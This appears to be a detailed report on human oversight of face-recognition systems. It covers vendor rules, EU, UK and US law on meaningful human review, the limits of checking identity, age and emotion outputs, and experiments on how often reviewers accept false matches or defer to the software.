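Motorola Solutions, which sells video security systems, calls "human-in-the-loop" the overarching design principle for its AI, meaning that its systems help people make better decisions and do not replace human intelligence. The principle would cover an operator who compares every pair of faces before a guard acts, but also one who watches many alerts at once. A buyer would need the product's operating procedures to tell which arrangement Motorola intends.

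Some vendors have held the product back. In 2018, Google said its cloud division would not offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Axon, which makes police body cameras, said in 2019 that it would not add face matching to them for now, after its ethics board advised against it. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that match faces with a watchlist. The Associated Press reported that officers on patrol would not receive the matches and that staff would analyse them later. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, because a false match cannot lead officers to stop someone during the trial.

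| Vendor's rules | Who reviews | Which results | What is monitored | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, law enforcement (contract) | A trained person | Identifications that could affect civil liberties | No error measurement required | Amazon |
| Amazon, other customers (advice) | A person | Results that affect rights, privacy or access to services | Accuracy, through occasional retests | The customer |
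| Clearview AI | The police user | Every match | Searches and their stated purpose | The police agency |
| Motorola Solutions (design principle) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these rules requires customers to send the vendor regular counts of false matches, so a vendor that relies on the rules will mostly hear about errors that lead to a complaint or a news story.

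### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this advice into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Police searches of street video are one example. This category excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as a bank's selfie check.

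Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. These requirements closely resemble goal A5 in Microsoft's Standard. The provider can build oversight into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

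Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's introduction, one of them may be the person operating the system, and a log entry can be enough to record the checks. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the results, which gives an auditor a record to inspect.

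A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted one in five false matches. If two reviewers each had that error rate and made errors independently, only one false match in 25 would get past both. But two strangers who look very alike will probably fool both reviewers. If both accepted the same fifth of false matches, the second reviewer would catch none that the first missed.

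The rule also has a large exception, because EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The deployer must still provide human oversight when the exception applies.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
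- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need
- monitor the system, and tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- suspend use in that case
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

The first of these duties gives a vendor's advice legal force once it is part of the instructions for use. If the instructions for a high-risk product required a threshold of 99, a deployer that ignored it would break the law. A company that adapts a general face-matching service for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider, with the duty to design the oversight.

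Police who want to search recordings for a particular suspect also need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, no later than 48 hours after starting. The first search to identify an unknown suspect is exempt if it rests on objective facts linked to the offence. Police may not rely on the match alone for a decision that harms someone legally. Separate rules ban most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack.

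Article 72 requires the provider to have a monitoring plan for actively collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. This goes further than the vendors' rules above, because the provider can't just wait for complaints. However, the duty does not extend to sensitive operational data held by police, so a vendor might never learn which of its system's matches for police were false, even if its monitoring plan is otherwise thorough.

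These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery. The ban on most live police use of remote biometric identification has applied since February 2025. A vendor that claims in late 2026 to "comply with Article 14" is describing preparation for a future duty, and a buyer should ask for evidence.

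### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Data protection law already applies to many uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a bank account because of a failed selfie check could well qualify. The restriction is tighter for decisions based on biometric data that identifies people, which generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

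A deployer can avoid the restriction on fully automated decisions by involving a person, but European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a clerk routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as fully automated. A deployer that relies on review should therefore be able to show what information reviewers see and how often they overrule the system.

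The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan after receiving the agency's score. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case did not involve faces, and the ruling may not apply to every similarity score. But it makes it risky to treat a similarity score as mere information when the reviewer almost always follows it.

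In some cases, Article 22 also gives people the right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision. This is more like a complaints procedure than human review in the sense used here, because the bank may already have closed the account by then.

The UK changed its version of these rules in February 2026, when the main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It allows more automated decisions but keeps tight restrictions on significant decisions that use biometric data to identify people. A parallel set of rules covers the police.

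### The Bridges judgment

In August 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully in using NeoFace Watch, a product of the Japanese company NEC, to compare people in public places with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras in Cardiff, brought the case. The court found that police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras, that their data protection assessment was inadequate, and that they had not met their equality duty, despite promising human review.

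The equality duty requires public authorities in Britain to consider how their actions might contribute to discrimination. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. NEC had kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reason but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty.

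An operator reviewed each match before officers approached anyone, and the lower court had counted this in the force's favour. The Court of Appeal found the review insufficient for two reasons. The duty concerns what an authority finds out and considers when it makes decisions, so checking individual matches later cannot replace that work. People also make mistakes when they identify faces, as criminal courts have long recognised.

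If a system wrongly flags women from one ethnic group ten times as often as other women, an operator who rejects nine out of ten false matches in every group prevents 90% of the wrongful stops. Women from that group are still ten times as likely as other women to be wrongly stopped.

The force could not have found such a gap in its own alerts, because it deleted the data of people who did not match anyone on the watchlist. This protected their privacy but left no record of how many people from each group had passed the cameras. The court accepted the reason for deletion and concluded that the software needed separate testing. It did not find that NEC's software was biased or that human review was useless. Its ruling on equality applies to public authorities, so a private shop would not have the same duty.

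### US state laws

The United States has no general federal law on human review of face matches, though the Federal Trade Commission has used consumer protection law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. States have written more specific rules. California's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who sees only "match" or "no match" would struggle to meet this standard.

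Washington State's 2020 law on public agencies' use of face recognition is closer to a full set of safeguards. Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects need "meaningful human review" by trained people who can change them. Agencies must test the service before deployment, under the conditions in which they will use it. Vendors must make independent testing possible, and if a test finds material, unfair differences between groups, they must produce and carry out a plan to reduce those differences. Police may not use a match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest.

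The law also requires agencies to take reasonable steps to get the best results by following all the developer's guidance. A Washington sheriff who ignored a vendor's advice on thresholds could therefore face a legal challenge, even if the vendor had agreed to an exception. The duty does not apply to private companies, so a shop in Seattle could ignore the same advice without breaking this law.

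## Which face outputs a person can check: identity, age and emotion

Most rules on human review cover the reviewer's training, authority and access to information. These help only if the reviewer can find out when the software is wrong, which depends on the type of output. A reviewer can often verify a person's identity or age, but rarely their emotion. Anyone planning safeguards should therefore work out whether an output can be checked before hiring people to review it.

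### Identity

Two photos either show the same person or they don't, however alike the faces look. Suppose a thief tries to open a bank account with a stolen identity card and looks enough like its owner that the software reports a match. A reviewer who only compares the faces may well make the same mistake. But she can phone the owner on a number the bank already holds, or ask the applicant for a second document.

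The extra evidence has to be independent of the resemblance. If police show a witness the photo the software picked and she says "that's him", she may be reacting to the same likeness, so her agreement adds little. The evidence also has to arrive in time. A guard at a stadium gate has a few seconds per visitor and can't make phone calls, so he needs something like a ticket with a name on it.

A reviewer can also check liveness results, because a real person either was or wasn't in front of the camera. A bank that doubts a result can ask the customer to visit a branch.

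### Age and the safety margin

Age also has a correct answer, set by the date of birth, but a photograph doesn't show it. A reviewer who looks at a selfie and decides that the person is "about 19" is only adding a second guess to the software's. Unlike the software's guess, the reviewer's usually has no measured error rate.

The usual remedy, borrowed from shops, is to set a challenge age some years above the legal limit. Under the British "Challenge 25" policy, a cashier asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. Online services do the same with software. They let in anyone whose estimated age reaches the challenge age and send everyone else to a second check, such as showing a document.

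NIST's tests show why the margin is necessary. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran age-estimation software on about 11 million official photographs, and they have kept adding new products. One of the best in the August 2025 edition was a program from Regula. On immigration-office photos, its estimates for people aged 18 to 24 were off by 2.2 years on average, and half were off by more than about 1.7 years. If its errors for 17-year-olds were similar, and it overestimated as often as it underestimated, a service with no margin would admit at least a quarter of 17-year-olds.

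The next table shows the effect of a margin for a service with a legal age limit of 18. It applies the program's measured pass rates to 1,000 people of each age.

| True age | Admitted, challenge age 25 | Sent to second check | Admitted, challenge age 28 | Sent to second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 (wrongly) | 976 | 5 (wrongly) | 995 |
| 18 | 40 | 960 | 8 | 992 |
| 19 | 76 | 924 | 19 | 981 |
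| 20 | 120 | 880 | 31 | 969 |

A challenge age of 25 would let in 24 of the 17-year-olds and only one of 1,000 14-year-olds. It would also require 96% of 18-year-olds, who can all legally enter, to prove their age another way. In practice, customers aged 18 to 20 would depend on this second check, and the software would mainly save older adults from having to prove their age. A deployer that expects the second check to be a rare exception will give it too little capacity.

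### What the average error leaves out

Vendors often advertise the average error, but Hanaoka and colleagues consider it the wrong measure for age checks, because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. Two of the programs they tested, one from Cyberlink and one from Yoti, had the same average error of 3.5 years on the immigration photos. With a challenge age of 25, the Cyberlink program would have admitted 14.9% of 17-year-olds and the Yoti program 7.2%. A buyer should ask for the share of people just under the legal limit who pass at the challenge age the service will use.

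The rates in the table are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth, so they can hide large differences between groups. A program from Innovatrics admitted 4.8% of 17-year-olds by the same kind of average, but it admitted about 17% of the girls born in East Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe.

Immigration offices take photos with standard equipment, and more children passed when the photos were poorer, so the results for a selfie in a dim bedroom could be considerably worse. NIST also didn't test people who wear make-up or disguises to look older, or people who can try again with a different pose.

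The technology is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that a program from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 in NIST's May 2026 update, at 1.7%. The article doesn't give the ages or groups that rate covers, so it may not be comparable with the 2.4% in the table.

### Age checks in the UK and Australia

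Since July 2025, British law has required many online services to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes how 32 services did this, using information that Ofcom, the communications regulator, required them to provide. The sample isn't representative, but it covers more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. Of these services, 91% offered facial age estimation and 84% offered to match the user's face with a photo ID.

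Just under two-thirds of the services that used facial age estimation had set a challenge age. The most common was 21, in a range from 20 to 25. With the same software, a challenge age of 21 admits at least as many 17-year-olds as one of 25, and almost certainly more. Two pornography services used some age-estimation products with no challenge age, and one of them called its product a "no threshold model". Ofcom expects such services to show that they have another mechanism that works equally well. I would distrust a yes-or-no answer from a product like this, because the deployer can't see how close each decision was.

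Some services handle disputes badly. Fifteen let users appeal through customer support or manual review, but Ofcom doesn't say what the staff look at. If they look at the selfie again, they are only making another guess at the user's age, whereas a date of birth on a document would settle the dispute. Two services only let users retry the same method. Only six could supply figures on how many appeals succeeded.

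Retries also help children pass. If a 17-year-old had a 2.4% chance of passing each time and every attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 22% chance of getting in. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who looks young will look young in most pictures, so one person's attempts are not independent. The added risk is still a good reason to limit retries, as some of the services do.

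Like impostors let into an office, children whom age-estimation software wrongly admits won't complain. To find them, a service would have to request proof of age from a random sample of the people who passed.

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The trial's report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial*, found no substantial technological limits to age estimation in Australia, but it devotes a section to the importance of "buffer thresholds", its term for the safety margin. Lawyers call a sequence of checks, each for people the previous one could not clear, a "waterfall", as in the title of Mottau and Blendell's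 *Towards a waterfall model* (2025).

The last step is harder at 16 than at 18. According to *Age Assurance Technology Trial*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the findings, official records give the strongest assurance but can exclude people who have no identity documents. Many 16-year-olds have no driving licence, and they can't hold a credit card. Australian law also forbids platforms from making government identification the only option. The UK plans restrictions for under-16s in spring 2027. Griffiths (2026), writing to the government on Ofcom's behalf, expects age checks at 16 to be feasible but with fewer methods than at 18. With a three-year margin, most people aged 16 to 18 would need one of those methods.

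A document check also turns the question of age back into one of identity. The document proves that somebody is 18, and the service then has to establish that it belongs to the user. Both the software and a reviewer are likely to wrongly match a 16-year-old to her older sister's passport. But the reviewer now has a claim to investigate, which she didn't have with the selfie alone.

### Emotion and the missing answer

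Emotion software might label a job applicant "nervous" or a caller "angry", but scientists don't agree that any particular facial movement reliably reveals what a person feels.

The case for reading emotions from faces goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. From the 1960s, he and his colleagues showed photographs of posed expressions to people in many countries, including isolated communities in Papua New Guinea, and found that viewers tended to match the same faces with the same emotions. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, supported this idea with much more natural material, using a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type of expression tended to appear in particular situations, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

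In their review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, or no particular emotion, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

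The two findings can both be true, because a pattern can be real across millions of videos and still be too weak to show what one applicant feels. The network in the 2021 study learned its categories from people's descriptions of faces, so its results concern which expressions appear on which occasions, not confirmed feelings. A product that labels individuals' emotions needs much stronger evidence than either study provides.

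Human review can hide this weakness. In an invented example, a call centre analyses 1,000 video calls, and 50 of the callers are angry. Twenty of the angry callers scowl, and so do 95 of the other 950. The software labels all 115 scowling callers "angry", but only 20 of them (17%) are. A reviewer who watches the same videos and also assumes that a scowl means anger will agree with all 115 labels, so the company could report 100% agreement between its software and its staff.

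Adding reviewers who share the assumption would not help. The company could ask the callers how they felt, as researchers often do, but people may not know or may not want to say, especially to their employer. If a company can get honest answers by asking, it has little need for the software.

A reviewer could check a narrower claim. If the software reports only that a caller's eyebrows are lowered, she can look at the video to see whether they are, though she still can't confirm what the lowered eyebrows mean.

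### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU ban

In June 2022, Microsoft began removing these features from Face rather than relying on reviewers. It closed the estimates of emotion, gender and age to new customers on 21 June and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It also withdrew detection of smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup.

For emotion, Microsoft cited privacy concerns, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalising the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and groups of people. Microsoft (2022) said the decision applied its Standard's fitness-for-purpose rules, and that it would also scrutinise systems that infer emotion from sources other than faces.

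These reasons don't explain the rest of the list, which includes labels a reviewer can easily check, such as whether someone has a beard. Microsoft was also concerned that customers could use any of these labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Human review would not prevent this misuse, because a correct label can do as much harm as a wrong one. For example, accurate age estimates would help an employer who wants to reject older applicants.

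Microsoft's and Ofcom's decisions on age concern different uses of the same technology. Microsoft withdrew a general-purpose feature that customers could apply to anyone for any reason. Ofcom lists facial age estimation among the methods that can be highly effective, and accepts it for a single legal purpose, with a safety margin and a second check.

Microsoft kept one exception, for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. The app can tell a blind user that a friend is smiling, as a sighted person would see. The smile is no more reliable as a guide to the friend's feelings, but the user can ask, and no company is making a decision about the friend.

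The EU's AI Act has gone further since February 2025, banning systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introduction gives reasons much like Microsoft's, including doubts about the science and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. The ban doesn't cover detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system infers an emotion from it. The Act also doesn't count physical states such as pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban doesn't apply to a system that detects drowsy lorry drivers.

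Most other emotion recognition remains legal in the EU, though deployers will generally have to tell people they are using it. It will count as high-risk from December 2027, so a shop that labels its customers' moods will need someone to oversee the system. That person can stop the system when it is plainly malfunctioning, which is useful, but has no dependable way to tell which individual labels are wrong.

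### Which safeguards fit which outputs

| Output | What can settle it | What a reviewer can do | What monitoring can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents, records, other evidence | Reject a match after looking beyond the faces | False matches, where someone establishes the truth |
| Age | Date of birth | Check a document, not the selfie | Wrong admissions, from a sample of people who prove their age |
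| Visible expression | The image itself | Confirm or correct the description | Errors in the description |
| Emotion | No agreed outward sign | Agree or disagree | Complaints, and how often each label appears, but not the error rate |

A company can count how often its software labels people angry, but if that count doubles, the company can't tell whether people were angrier or the software got worse.

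If a deployer uses emotion labels to make decisions about individuals, neither human review nor post-release monitoring can show that those decisions are sound, and the remedy is to withdraw the feature. Sometimes a narrower product is enough. An advertising researcher who wants to know which of two jokes got more smiles can count the smiles without claiming that the viewers were happy. A call centre that wants to find dissatisfied customers can ask them at the end of the call. A vendor that keeps the labels and relies on human review should be able to say what evidence would lead a reviewer to reject a label.

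## How well people catch the system's mistakes

A 2026 study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security is the most relevant experiment on how often reviewers accept false matches. It tested people on faces that current commercial software confuses. Untrained reviewers rejected most of the false matches, but they accepted more of them when the software's threshold was strict. Other experiments have found that people do worse when they see the software's answer first or have to hurry.

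### The 2026 experiment

Edakoth and colleagues began with four commercial algorithms and about 9 million comparisons between photos of different people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million of these pairs. The ranges between these thresholds gave three levels of strictness. Pairs at the loosest level pass the one-in-1,000 threshold but not the one-in-10,000 threshold. Pairs at the strictest level pass even the one-in-100,000 threshold.

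At each level, the researchers took the three pairs that each algorithm scored as most alike. They showed 12 pairs to each of 801 volunteers who had no training in comparing faces. Nine were false matches from a single algorithm, three per level, and the other three were true pairs, which showed the same person on different days. The volunteers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

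The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true pairs. Their results on the false matches were as follows (the middle row's percentages are calculated from the published sensitivity and bias):

| Strictness level | False matches accepted | False matches rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
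| Strictest | 21% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, the share of false matches that reviewers detected fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest level, while the share they accepted more than doubled. The researchers overstate the decline in their discussion, where they write that detection of false matches "dropped by more than half."

A stricter threshold leaves errors that are harder to spot, but far fewer of them get past reviewers. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would accept about 90 of them. A threshold that allows one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would accept two or three.

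### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer could catch every false match by rejecting every match, so the share she catches is a poor measure of her skill on its own. Psychologists separate how well she can tell true pairs from false ones from which answer she leans towards when she is unsure.

Suppose a reviewer judges how alike two faces look and says "same person" when they look alike enough. Pairs showing the same person look more alike on average than pairs showing different people, but some lookalikes look more alike than some true pairs. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. A reviewer who favoured neither answer would be right about 82% of the time with a d′ of 1.81, and about 73% with a d′ of 1.24.

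To calculate d′, researchers convert each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, called a z-score, and subtract:

d′ = z(true pairs accepted) − z(false matches accepted)

At the loosest level, the rates of 67% and 8.5% have z-scores of 0.44 and −1.37, so d′ is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. At the strictest level, the 21% rate has a z-score of −0.81, and d′ falls to about 1.24.

Response bias, written c, is the average of the same two z-scores with the sign reversed. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards "different people", as the volunteers did at every level. Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c from 0.46 to 0.18 as a weaker lean at the strictest level. But the volunteers saw the levels in random order and didn't know which was which, so they couldn't apply a different standard to each. A simpler explanation is that c is measured from the midpoint between true and false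 pairs. When the false pairs look more alike, the midpoint moves closer to a standard that hasn't changed.

Reviewers' tendency to reject pairs matters because it turns away genuine customers. A bank whose staff turned away a third of them would soon tell the staff to be more lenient. The next table estimates how false matches would change if reviewers accepted more true pairs but their ability to tell true pairs from false ones stayed the same. It assumes that reviewers' impressions of how alike the faces are follow bell curves of equal width for true and false pairs.

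| True pairs accepted | False matches accepted, loosest level | False matches accepted, strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (measured) | 8.5% | 21% |
| 80% (estimated) | 17% | 35% |
| 90% (estimated) | 30% | 52% |

The bank might not have to go that far, because the experiment used the true pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest level, and ordinary customers should be easier to recognise. Still, any report of the 79% detection rate should include the 67% figure.

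### Differences between algorithms

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, and each missed no more than 1% of true pairs at any threshold. Yet at the strictest threshold, the volunteers accepted an estimated 17% of the false matches from algorithm A, 24% from B, 29% from C and 17% from D, based on the published sensitivity and bias. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers who plan to use human review should consider both how many errors a product makes and how well people catch them.

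This advice is sensible, but the experiment used too few face pairs to rank the products. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's matches, but they all saw the same three pairs at each level. If one pair of lookalikes fooled 60% of reviewers and the other two fooled 13% each, the average would be 29%, the same as for algorithm C. A buyer would need many more pairs to know whether the product or a few unusual faces caused the difference.

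### What could move the results up or down

The task was harder than usual because the false matches were the closest lookalikes at each level. Edakoth and colleagues therefore regard the results as roughly a lower limit for photos of this kind. Trained examiners would probably also do better.

Other features of the test made the task easier. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, and everyone faced the camera with a neutral expression. The volunteers had unlimited time and were not told the software's result. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to give that answer. The photos also came from only about 2,000 people, whereas a national database would contain closer lookalikes. The researchers had too few false matches beyond the one-in-a-million threshold to test any, and they expect reviewers to do worse on them.

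The experiment's results therefore apply best to a careful comparison of two good photos, such as an unhurried passport inspection, and much less to a police officer working from a security camera still.

### Passport officers, candidate lists and specialists

In an earlier experiment, published in 2014, David White and colleagues gave a face-matching test to passport officers, who compare faces for a living. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that the officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people. Individual officers ranged from 57% correct, only slightly better than guessing, to 95%. An applicant's chance of a correct decision could therefore depend heavily on which officer handled the application, and an average for the whole office would not show this.

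Candidate lists were even harder for people to judge. In a 2015 experiment, White and other colleagues had commercial software search a database of millions of images and return the eight faces most similar to each target. Participants picked out the right person only 45% of the time when that person was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list only 45% of the time when the person was absent. Passport staff who used the software daily at work made errors on more than half of the lists, as did students. In 2018, Heyer and colleagues found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the lists got longer.

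These results look far worse than those of the 2026 experiment, but the tasks are different. A reviewer who rejects 91.5% of wrong faces one at a time would reject all eight only about 49% of the time if the judgements were independent. They aren't quite independent, because people compare the candidates with one another, but the calculation still shows why a good result on single pairs doesn't carry over to lists. The software has also changed since 2015, and Edakoth and colleagues cite recent evidence that newer algorithms can make review harder, presumably because they return closer lookalikes.

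Forensic facial examiners and "super-recognisers" do better than the general public. Examiners learn to set aside their overall impression and compare individual facial features, and they may spend weeks or months on a single case. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. On difficult comparisons, they also require more similarity than other people do before they say "same person", which particularly helps to prevent false matches.

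Training can help other reviewers, depending on the method. In one experiment that Edakoth and colleagues cite, inexperienced people became more accurate after being instructed to focus on particular facial features. But "trained reviewer" can describe either a forensic examiner or someone who attended a morning's presentation. A deployer required to provide trained staff, as law enforcement users are under Amazon's terms, should be able to show that the training improved the staff's scores.

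### When reviewers see the software's answer

Most reviewers know what the software decided, because its decision put the pair on their screen. Researchers have tried to measure how much automation bias this can cause.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reported results from 343 volunteers who judged 12 pairs of faces. Howard and Sirotin later worked on the 2026 experiment, and the same government department paid for both. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. About half of these volunteers believed a computer had chosen the labels, and about half believed a person had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the labels so that each pair carried each one equally often.

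| Label | Different-person pairs accepted | True pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

People were more likely to agree with the labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. The differences in sensitivity (d′) were small enough to be due to chance, whereas sensitivity should have fallen clearly if labels distract people from the faces, as an earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested. The volunteers seem to have looked just as carefully but changed how much resemblance they needed before saying "same person". It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer had chosen the labels, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%).

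When people review reported matches, every pair effectively carries the label "same person", so the 25% figure is a better guide than the 19%. The difference is six more false matches accepted per 100. The effect could be larger in real work, because a reviewer who has seen a good system be right for months has much more reason to trust it than participants had to trust the labels behind these figures, which were wrong half the time.

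Carragher and Hancock studied more accurate systems in five experiments. People recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 with the computer's answer shown on screen. The researchers had run a real algorithm on the same pairs, and it got every one right. They changed some of its answers to study how people handle mistakes. In most of the experiments, they changed answers for the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold. They also told participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

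| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Also gives a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Less accurate, and people don't know its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Makes errors that most people would spot | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Makes errors that many people would miss | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

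The figures show the share of all pairs judged correctly. In every row, the system helped people, but they would have scored higher by copying all its answers. In the first experiment, copying would have produced two errors in 84 pairs, while the average participant made about 14. Showing a similarity score as well as the answer made no reliable difference.

People also failed to correct obvious mistakes. In the final experiment, one version of the system was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants were less accurate on those pairs when they saw the system's wrong answer, although Carragher and Hancock had expected them to fix these errors and beat the system. In the first experiment, accuracy on different-person pairs fell by an average of 15 percentage points when the system labelled them as the same person, though this figure comes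 from only two pairs.

However, people don't follow a system blindly. When its answers were right only 55% of the time, participants did about as well as they had alone, even if nobody had told them how inaccurate it was.

In a later experiment with a similar design, 160 people worked with a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Those who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved more overall, but they caught fewer of its mistakes than those who didn't. Fifteen people got every pair right, including those the system got wrong. A deployer might therefore do better to look for such people than to try to make all its reviewers more trusting or more sceptical.

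### Does adding a person make the system worse?

The system in Carragher and Hancock's study did better without human reviewers, but this does not necessarily mean a company should remove its reviewers. The participants could overrule the system in both directions. When they answered "same person" after it had correctly answered "different people", they created a false match that the system alone would not have made.

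Even a very poor reviewer cannot increase the number of false matches if she sees only the matches the system reports. For example, a bank might automatically refuse every selfie that scores below its threshold and send the rest to a member of staff. She can reject a match, but she can't approve anyone the software has refused. The harm she can do is to reject genuine customers, and overall accuracy counts that error the same as letting in a thief.

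The result for the whole team is more relevant to a fallback, where a wrong decision to overrule the software can admit an impostor. Deployers should therefore count delayed customers and admitted impostors separately. If a company reports only that its reviewers are "84% accurate", a buyer can't tell how much of the remaining 16% is each kind of error.

Carragher and Hancock suggest another arrangement, in which the person and the software judge the faces independently and a formula combines their answers.

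### When false matches are rare

The volunteers in the 2026 experiment saw nine false matches in about ten minutes. Many reviewers would wait far longer to see one. The European border agency Frontex requires automated passport gates to accept fewer than one impostor in 1,000, according to Carragher and Hancock. If a gate only just met this standard, and a hypothetical one in 1,000 travellers was an impostor, it would make one false match per million travellers. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each traveller would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift and see a false match about once in 347 shifts.

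Someone who almost never sees an error will probably stop expecting one. The face-matching experiments support this only indirectly. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, made different-person pairs infrequent, and participants became more inclined to say "same person" during the session. But Carragher and Hancock saw a similar drift in tests where half the pairs showed different people, even among participants who got no help from the system, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Repetition alone seems to make people more accepting, which is a reason to compare reviewers' rejection rates at the start and end of a shift.

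Rarity also makes it hard to tell how good a reviewer is. The officer at the passport gate could accept every traveller for a year and still have a nearly perfect record, because very few should have been stopped.

### Time pressure

Reviewers often have only seconds, and short deadlines make them less accurate. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) gave people two to ten seconds per pair of faces, with an on-screen display showing whether they were keeping up. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but the time limit at which it began to fall ranged from eight seconds to two. Fysh and Bindemann later compared student card photos with good-quality portraits and found that people did worse with a four-second target.

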